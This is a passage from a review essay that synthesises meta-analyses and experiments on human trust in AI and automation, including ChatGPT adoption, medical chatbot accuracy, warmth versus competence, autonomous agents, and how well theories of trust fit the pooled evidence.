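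*Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 studies of ChatGPT alone, with over 14,000 respondents in 16 countries, so its results don't mix old and new systems. But it examined why people adopt ChatGPT rather than why they trust it. The factor closest to trust was credibility, meaning how trustworthy and accurate people think ChatGPT's output is. People who found ChatGPT more credible also found it more useful and easier to use. Too few studies had measured perceived humanness or transparency to pool the results, so this meta-analysis can't test the older findings on either.

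### Acceptance compared with trust

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled much more evidence on a related question, how people respond to AI compared with a human in the same role. It covers 287 effects from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human (d = −.15, 95% interval −.22 to −.08).

This outcome, "acceptance", covers everything from favourable beliefs about AI to a decision to use it in place of a person. It differs from trust partly because it depends on the alternatives. A patient who rates her trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7 and in her doctor at 6 trusts both, but her ratings count as evidence against accepting AI. Someone without a doctor may accept a chatbot that he rates at only 3. In the model that Samaniego Cho and colleagues tested, the perceived usefulness of AI affected acceptance indirectly,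 through trust and attitudes.

The next table shows how much the gap between AI and humans changed when the AI had a particular feature. Positive numbers mean the change was in the AI's favour. The adjusted figures control for 21 other features of the AI, the task, the participants and the study.

| Feature of the AI | Effects with the feature | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable than people at the task | 21 | .26 (p = .035) | .48 (p < .001) |
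| General-purpose | 37 | .06 (p = .567) | .28 (p = .007) |
| Reliable | 78 | .05 (p = .488) | −.08 (p = .283) |
| Humanlike | 18 | −.15 (p = .274) | −.38 (p = .009) |
| Acts instead of only advising | 153 | −.17 (p = .015) | −.34 (p < .001) |

The general-purpose systems, which include ChatGPT, did better than specialised ones only after adjustment, so their advantage depends on the statistical model. The disadvantage for humanlike AI also depends on the model, and it seems to contradict the positive correlations between anthropomorphism and trust. Both results could be correct, since a humanlike program may earn more trust than a plain one but compare less favourably with a real person. However, 18 effects are too few to establish this.

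The reliability result is less surprising than it looks. The coding scheme has only two categories, and the other 209 effects fall under "not reliable/high error". Many of those studies probably gave participants no information about errors. If so, the comparison can't show that people are indifferent to reliability.

### Accuracy and errors that people notice

Experiments on language models give better evidence about individual factors. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people read 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. An AI system wrote the exchanges, and the researchers classed ten of the answers as accurate and five as inaccurate. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the accurate advice on a seven-point scale (95% interval 1.88 to 2.14).

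The interval is too narrow because the analysis didn't account for differences between individual texts. Five inaccurate answers also can't represent all the ways a chatbot might be wrong, and no clinician checked the classification. But the direction of the effect is consistent with the older experiments on reliability. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) is also consistent with them, as it found that a language model's apparent competence had the largest effect on trust.

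Participants in the medical study could often recognise bad advice without help, but on average 23% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. For the headache with disturbed vision, 36% agreed and 42% disagreed.

In less familiar tasks, people may need someone to tell them the right answer, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants tended to rely heavily on the models from the start, then relied on them less when they saw evidence of mistakes. A good record therefore mostly maintained their reliance rather than increasing it.

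Accuracy may affect trust less in daily use than in an experiment with feedback, because users may miss many of an assistant's errors. If they notice only a quarter of them, an assistant that is right 80% of the time will seem right 95% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will seem right 97.5% of the time. An improvement of ten percentage points, which halves the number of errors, would look like 2.5 points and might hardly affect users' trust.

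People may also initially rely more on a language model than on a person. In the last of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted language-model advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also helped the language models more than it helped the humans. The meta-analysis of acceptance, by contrast, found a slight preference for humans. The results may differ because reasoning questions have right answers, and people may expect a computer to be good at them.

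### Expressed confidence

A language model can word the same answer confidently or cautiously, while an alarm only sounds or stays silent. Yu's 30 factors don't include expressed confidence, so the older evidence gives little basis for predicting how that wording affects trust.

Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference, and that participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its answer. If participants didn't hear the cautious answers as cautious, the study hardly tested whether caution lowers trust. The researchers also didn't test every combination of tone, accuracy and disclaimers, and they didn't randomise the order of the scenarios, so everyone could have read them in the same order.

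Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. Their wording ranged from a statement that the chatbot could not diagnose to advice to consult a healthcare provider, so weak disclaimers may have hidden the effect of stronger ones. By contrast, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) links overconfidence to overreliance in its title. This doesn't necessarily contradict the medical study, because reliance and reported trust can respond differently.

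### Warmth and humanlike style

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* compared the effects of competence and warmth on trust, each at three levels. Going from the lowest to the highest level raised trust by 2.31 points for competence and 0.60 points for warmth. The published effect size (d) for competence is .72, and the same calculation gives about .19 for warmth.

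Most of these gains came from reaching the medium level. Going from medium to maximal competence added only 0.34 points, and warmth above the medium level had no significant effect. If popular assistants are already reasonably competent and friendly, differences between them may have much smaller effects on trust than .72 and .19.

The experiment also found that showing an understanding of someone's feelings (cognitive empathy) raised trust by about half a point, while seeming to share those feelings (affective empathy) had no detectable effect. A meta-analysis that averaged the two under "humanlike behaviour" would hide this difference.

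In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) found the opposite ranking, with warmth affecting trust more than competence did. In their trust game, 400 people in the United States could each send up to ten tokens to another player, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The other player was described as human or AI, warm or cold, and highly skilled or unskilled. Warmth had an effect of roughly d = .65 on the amount sent, compared with .21 for competence.

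| Other player | Tokens sent when warm | Tokens sent when cold |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 |

Warmth in this experiment meant goodwill, though. The warm player was a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant, and the cold one was an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. A player's goodwill determines how much money the participant gets back, whereas skill might only help an opponent keep more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what Lee and See call purpose than about a friendly tone. Participants also only read that they were playing with "an AI agent" and never talked to a language model.

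Evidence on whether a friendly style increases trust is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people placed more trust in an extroverted financial adviser based on a language model, even though its guidance was worse. *Personalized to Persuade* cites evidence that warmth makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer when they are very uncertain. If this holds widely, warmth would influence users most when they are least able to spot an error.

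Surveys have not settled whether people trust language-model assistants more when they seem humanlike. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students who found ChatGPT more humanlike did not trust it significantly more. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, found a moderate positive correlation between humanlikeness and trust across 62 studies with 18,878 participants. But two of the four humanlike features they examined were appearance and movement, which a text assistant usually lacks.

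Language models' lack of a body could also matter more in some countries than in others. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, compared trust in AI with and without a body in China and the United States. They suggest that Americans saw both mainly as tools, while Chinese participants judged AI with a body more as they would judge a person. If so, findings about robots may apply better to language models in the United States than in China.

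### Experience, expertise and general trust

Denecke and Gabarron found no significant relationship between trust and health literacy or previous use of a chatbot for medical advice. But participants rated their own health literacy by how confidently they understood health information, and only six of the 115 said they were not confident, so the study could easily have missed a relationship. It also didn't report whether people with more knowledge were better at distrusting the wrong answers, which is the more useful question about expertise.

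In De Duro and colleagues' survey, younger men trusted language models more than older women did, although age and gender had almost no average effect in Yu's meta-analysis. Comparing younger men with older women will tend to show a larger difference than comparing people by age or gender alone. The difference may also reflect who had already used language models.

Their questionnaire deserves some caution too. They developed it because they thought older scales missed important features of conversations with language models, and it measures both emotional closeness and reliance. However, one of the reliance statements is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". Agreeing with it raises a person's trust score, even if she agrees because she checks everything.

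General trust in AI seems to affect how much people respond to a language model. *Just the Facts* (2026) combined three experiments in which people talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. The pooled analysis had 2,594 participants, including 897 in control groups. For each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, the conversation reduced belief by about two more points on a 100-point scale (95% credible interval 1.04 to 3.08). The belief of someone who rated their trust at 6 would fall by about eight points more than that of someone who rated it at 2.

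Random assignment shows that the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It does not show that trust caused the effect to differ between people, since trusting people may also be more open to persuasion in general. In these experiments, that openness led them away from conspiracy theories, but it could do harm if an AI argued for a false claim.

### What carries over

This table sorts the main older findings by how well they fit the evidence on language models.

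| Older finding | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People trust a machine more when it performs better | Carries over | The effect appears in both experiments on accuracy or competence, but probably depends on whether people notice errors |
| General trust in technology affects people's responses | Carries over | People with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more after talking with it |
| Explanations raise trust, but not always good judgement | Carries over in part | Explanations from a language model led people to accept more right and more wrong answers |
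| People adjust their trust after failures | Changes | A fluent error may go unnoticed until someone points it out |
| Humanlike features raise trust | Changes | Friendliness had a small effect next to competence, and a text assistant has no face or body |
| Expertise affects trust | Untested | The medical study had too little variation in health literacy and did not examine how well people spotted errors |
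| Trust responds when a machine's reliability changes | Untested for new releases | None of these experiments replaced the model partway through |

The last row matters because users may keep an outdated opinion of an assistant after an update improves it or makes it worse at a task they care about. In one of the older experiments, trust in an automated aid fell even as the aid became more reliable. Researchers could test this directly by giving regular users a new model, telling only half of them about the change, and tracking their trust separately for tasks on which the model had improved, declined or stayed the same.

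The two studies also don't show how people treat a language model's advice when a mistake could harm them. Participants in the medical study only said what they would do about imaginary symptoms, and each token in the trust game was worth one penny.

### Assistants that act on their own

Some assistants now carry out long tasks, such as planning a trip, booking it and dealing with a cancelled flight. The user decides whether to hand over the whole task, often without seeing each step. If all 50 steps of a task have to be right and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish about 61% of tasks without an error, compared with 36% for one that gets 98% right. A real agent may catch some of its own mistakes, but someone who judges it by a few correct steps could still trust it far too much with the whole task.

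The meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang has the largest body of related evidence. After adjustment, people's acceptance of AI was .34 standard deviations lower when it acted with little or no human intervention than when it only gave advice. But many systems could fit that description by making a single decision, such as whom to hire. The result suggests that people are reluctant to give up control, but it doesn't show how their trust changes while an agent works for hours.

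*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to testing an AI acting independently. In simulated course-planning sessions with 157 participants, a human adviser sometimes overlooked an invalid course. In some sessions an AI assistant monitored the conversation and flagged the error automatically, and in others the adviser asked it to check. The adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser, but trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it corrected them, whether automatically or on request.

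With about 26 people in each of the six conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. Comparing 52 people who saw an error with 52 who didn't gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .55. The AI also had one narrow job, and a person remained in charge. An agent that quietly fixes problems may likewise get little credit from its user, but this experiment can't establish that.

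In the trust game, people sent a self-interested AI about 1.4 fewer tokens than a self-interested human, but trusted the two equally when both aimed for what was best for the participant. This hints that an agent's goals affect how much people trust it. That matters when delegating long tasks, because a competent agent can still pursue the wrong aim. In practice, though, users don't get a reliable one-line description of an agent's intentions.

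In *Rethinking Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Chakraborty, Baltes and colleagues (2025) recommend that studies of trust look at more than whether programmers accept the code an assistant generates. Acceptance of individual suggestions is an especially poor measure of trust in an agent that changes dozens of files before anyone reviews them. Researchers could instead record how large a job people delegate, how often they check the agent's work and whether they interrupt it before a mistake spreads.

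Older studies of people supervising automation may be more relevant to these agents than studies of chatbots, because operators of automated plants also had to decide when to check the system and when to take over. Sato, Inman and colleagues found that people who trusted an automated system's performance looked at it less often, and the same could happen with agents. But checking an agent's work may take as long as doing the job, whereas glancing at a gauge takes a second, so even a distrustful user might not check.

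## What the pooled findings say about theories of trust

New kinds of machine appear faster than researchers can run experiments on them. A good theory of trust would predict how people will respond to a machine that nobody has studied. According to *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026), much of the discussion of trust in AI relies on frameworks from automation research that still haven't been validated enough. Meta-analyses could help test these frameworks only if the pooled results fit some of them better than others.

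### Four accounts of trust

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued that people trust someone who seems to have ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence means wanting to do the trusting person good for reasons besides profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and it includes honesty. A general propensity to trust also matters, especially before people know anything about each other. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as they get to know each other.

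Lee and See say that trust in automation rests on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, but they don't expect trust to develop from them in a fixed order. An operator who has read what a controller is for but has never seen it run may start with faith in its purpose.

Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies of automation and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with a system. Pak (2017) explains in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that age and culture should affect dispositional trust, and the type of task should affect situational trust.

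The grouping into human, system and context factors predicts least. It implies only that each group contains something that affects trust.

For each account, this table gives a pooled result that would count against it and the closest result so far. The correlations for AI come from Yu's meta-analysis.

| Account | Result that would count against it | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, benevolence, integrity | Benevolence or integrity is unrelated to trust | Both correlations are positive (.27 and .20), but far below the one for ability (.70) |
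| Performance, process, purpose | Knowing how a machine works, or why it exists, makes no difference | None for process, since transparency correlates .26 with trust; little pooled evidence on purpose |
| Dispositional, situational, learned | Traits, circumstances or experience make no difference | Age (−.01) and task risk (.03) have almost no average effect, but propensity to trust (.25) and experience with AI (.20) do |
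| Human, system, context | No factor in one of the groups has an effect | The average for human factors in robot studies was only .09 in 2011, but several were significant by 2021 |

None of these results refutes a theory of trust. Of the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues proposed, ability has by far the highest correlation with trust, but they left open which quality matters most in which situation. They also defined trust as something people place in a party that seems to act with a will of its own, so a defender of their theory could dismiss any conflicting result about alarms or autopilots as outside its scope.

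The positive correlations for benevolence and integrity are also weak support. They could arise even if only perceived ability affects trust, because people who think an AI is able may also think well of it in other ways. If perceived ability correlated .39 with benevolence and .29 with integrity, those two would have the correlations with trust that Yu reports, .27 and .20, without having any effect of their own. Ruling this out requires the correlations among the three perceptions as well as their correlations with trust.

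The findings on task risk come closest to distinguishing between the theories. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, people weigh their trust against the risk when they decide whether to act, so a riskier task can change what they do without changing their trust. The average correlation between task risk and trust is near zero, which fits this model better than an account in which circumstances shape trust itself. But the correlations vary widely between studies, and risk may raise trust in some tasks and lower it in others. An account in which circumstances shape trust is compatible with both effects if it doesn't predict their direction.

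### Why performance can't decide between them

A strong effect of performance would fit all four accounts. Mayer and colleagues would take it as evidence that people respond to ability, and Lee and See as evidence that they respond to performance. Hoff and Bashir could attribute it to learned trust, and the meta-analysts would count it as a system factor. Since all four predict it, finding it wouldn't favour one over another. In Yu's experiments, transparency had a larger average effect than performance, but that doesn't help us choose between the accounts either, because none of them ranks the two.

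The order in which people learn about a machine looks like a better test. Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter more with time, whereas Lee and See describe a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which a written description gave operators faith in the automation's purpose from the start. That result could still fit Mayer's model, because the description gave operators the kind of information that people usually acquire later. Researchers could run a clearer test by varying when people learn about a machine's purpose and tracking how much that knowledge affects their trust over several weeks. Meta-analysts have few such experiments to pool, because most studies measure trust once.

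### What a list of antecedents leaves out

Unlike a causal model, a list of antecedents and their average effects doesn't specify what changes what, under which conditions or how quickly.

A pooled correlation doesn't show mediation, the steps by which a factor affects trust. Transparency might raise trust because people check how a machine works and find the method sound, or because a detailed display looks competent whether or not anyone reads it. Either could produce the correlation of .26 between transparency and trust, but in the second case a display of meaningless details might raise trust just as much.

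It also leaves out interactions. Mayer and colleagues argue that a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can each undermine trust, so strength in one may be of little use without the others. These invented ratings, on a seven-point scale, show how an average can hide this:

| Machine | Trust if people require both qualities | Trust if each quality adds separately |
|---|---|---|
| Neither able nor benevolent | 2 | 1 |
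| Able only | 2 | 3 |
| Benevolent only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 5 |

In both columns, ability raises trust by two points on average. But if people require both qualities, making a machine more able does not raise trust among users who think it is working against them. Lee and See describe a real interaction in a study of a navigation aid for drivers. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in their own knowledge of the roads.

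The pooled findings also don't show how trust changes over time. Lee and See describe a loop in which trust leads people to use automation, and using it shows them how well it works, which changes their trust. Two operators whose trust differs only slightly at first can therefore end up with very different levels of trust, if one uses a good controller and learns to trust it while the other steers by hand and never finds out how well it works. In a survey a year later, experience and trust would be correlated, and each would partly have caused the other.

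Lee and Moray modelled such changes in 1994 with an equation that tracked operators from moment to moment. According to Lee and See, it accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in the overall pattern of reliance. That is far more than the weak correlation between trust and dependence across people would suggest, although some of it may reflect people's tendency to carry on with whatever they were doing. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, writes that researchers still do not fully understand how trust builds up and changes during use.

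### Testing paths with pooled correlations

Meta-analytic structural equation modelling goes further than a list by testing whether a proposed set of paths between variables fits the pooled data. The analyst usually starts by pooling the correlations between each pair of variables, from whichever studies report them, into a single matrix. The analyst then estimates the strength of each path and checks how closely the paths reproduce the matrix.

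Samaniego Cho and colleagues presented an analysis of this kind at a psychology convention in 2026. They applied a newer version of the method, which combines the two stages, to data from 40 studies and 36,403 people. In their model, people who find AI useful trust it more (path of .75), and people who trust it more intend to use it (.43). Multiplying the two paths gives .32, the indirect effect of usefulness on intention through trust. Performance expectancy has a separate indirect effect of .30 on intention through attitudes.

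The two routes may be less separate than they look, because perceived usefulness is nearly the same as performance expectancy. The two terms come from different questionnaires, so the model may partly reflect which questionnaire each study used.

The matrix also has many gaps. Five variables form ten pairs, so 43 complete sets would contain 430 correlations, but Samaniego Cho and colleagues had 110. Different paths in the model therefore depend on different studies, with different people and kinds of AI, and the complete model may not describe any one group.

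A more basic limit is that correlations can't show which variable affects the other. *Painting A Holistic Picture of Trust in and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, by Anton, Oesterreich and colleagues, pooled 45 studies of chatbots and voice assistants and put trust before usefulness, the opposite of the order in the 2026 analysis. It found that trust affected intention to use only through usefulness. Santini and colleagues likewise put ChatGPT's credibility before its usefulness.

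The pooled correlations published by Anton and colleagues show how much the order matters. Trust correlates .61 with usefulness and .48 with intention, and usefulness correlates .63 with intention. This table shows what follows from those three figures under each order:

| Effect on intention | Trust comes first | Usefulness comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, directly | .15 | .15 |
| Usefulness, directly | .54 | .54 |
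| Trust, through usefulness | .33 | – |
| Usefulness, through trust | – | .09 |

Both versions reproduce the three correlations perfectly, so an analyst has to choose between them on other grounds, such as an experiment that makes an assistant more useful and then measures trust. If trust comes first, it has a total effect of .48, most of it through usefulness. If usefulness comes first, only about a seventh of its effect goes through trust.

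The method can still rule out some models. If usefulness affected intention only through trust, their correlation should be the product of their correlations with trust, .61 × .48, or .29. The observed correlation is far higher, at .63, so trust can't be the only link between the two for these assistants. This doesn't refute the 2026 model, which includes the route through attitudes and covers other kinds of AI.

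Path models of this kind also provide little evidence about Mayer's three qualities if they combine them. Anton and colleagues treated beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity as one variable called trust. *Trust in AI and its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) reports two studies that distinguished trust in an AI's functions from a more human-like trust. Trust in its functions had the larger total effect on people's intention to use it. Pooling studies that keep such distinctions would test the theories better than pooling more studies with a single trust score.

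### Trust between people as a comparison

Mayer's model is about people, so results on trust between people should be a useful contrast. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 2,185 effects from 338 studies, but only 60 of the effects came from experiments. In those experiments, only someone's reputation (d = .37) and their closeness to the person judging them (d = .22) significantly predicted how trustworthy they seemed.

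A cooperative rather than individualistic partner had a larger estimated effect than these, at .57, but with only two studies its interval ran from −.61 to 1.75. The result for reputation is also less certain than its published interval of .22 to .51 suggests. Like the intervals in the 2011 robot meta-analysis, that one accounts only for sampling error. Allowing for differences between the 17 studies widens it to −.02 to .76.

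The correlations give a different ranking. Belonging to the same group had one of the strongest links with perceived trustworthiness (r = .57), while reputation ranked much lower (r = .27). In experiments, group membership had an effect of only d = .21, which was not significant. A correlation of .57 converts to a d of 1.39, so the gap between surveys and experiments is even larger here than in the research on automation.

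Hancock and colleagues used their results to extend a diagram of Mayer's model, with wider arrows for stronger effects. The pooled results can justify the widths of the arrows, but their directions need other evidence.

Several correlations for trust in people are close to Yu's correlations for trust in AI. The number in brackets is how many results each correlation is based on.

| Factor | Trust in people (r) | Trust in AI (ρ) |
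|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | .22 (10) | .25 (12) |
| Performance of the person or AI trusted | .28 (7) | .24 (68) |
| Transparency | .48 (2) | .26 (66) |
| Risk | −.04 (3) | .03 (18) |
| Age of the person trusting | .07 (26) | −.01 (22) |
| Gender (positive: women trust more) | .10 (19) | .04 (17) |

The similarities suggest that propensity plays a modest role and age a small one in trust in people as well as in machines. They don't show that the two kinds of trust work the same way, since different processes can produce the same correlation. Yu also corrected for unreliable questionnaires, which raises the AI figures slightly.

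Differences between trust in people and trust in AI are just as hard to interpret, because the studies differ in the length of the acquaintance as well as the kind of partner. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues, in which trust in people at work correlated .67 with ability and .63 with benevolence. For AI, Yu's figures are .70 and .27. The much lower figure for benevolence fits Lee and See's point that automation has no intentions of its own, only those of its designers. But it also fits Mayer's model, which predicts that benevolence will matter little early in a relationship. Colleagues may have known each other for years, while many participants in AI studies spend only a few minutes with the system.

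Hancock and colleagues suggest that trust in subordinates is currently the best guide to trust in automation, because automation usually takes a subservient role. Reliability correlates strongly with trust in a subordinate (.58, from two studies), but almost as strongly with trust in a supervisor (.57). The importance of reliability to trust in automation is therefore not evidence that people treat machines as subordinates in particular.

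An experiment can isolate the difference by changing only what people believe about their partner. Lee and See describe one by Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000), in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same controller took over in every case, but some participants thought it was another operator and others thought it was automatic. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the controller performed badly, but it was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when people thought their partner was a machine. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over control to a supposed human, but this concern made no difference with the machine.
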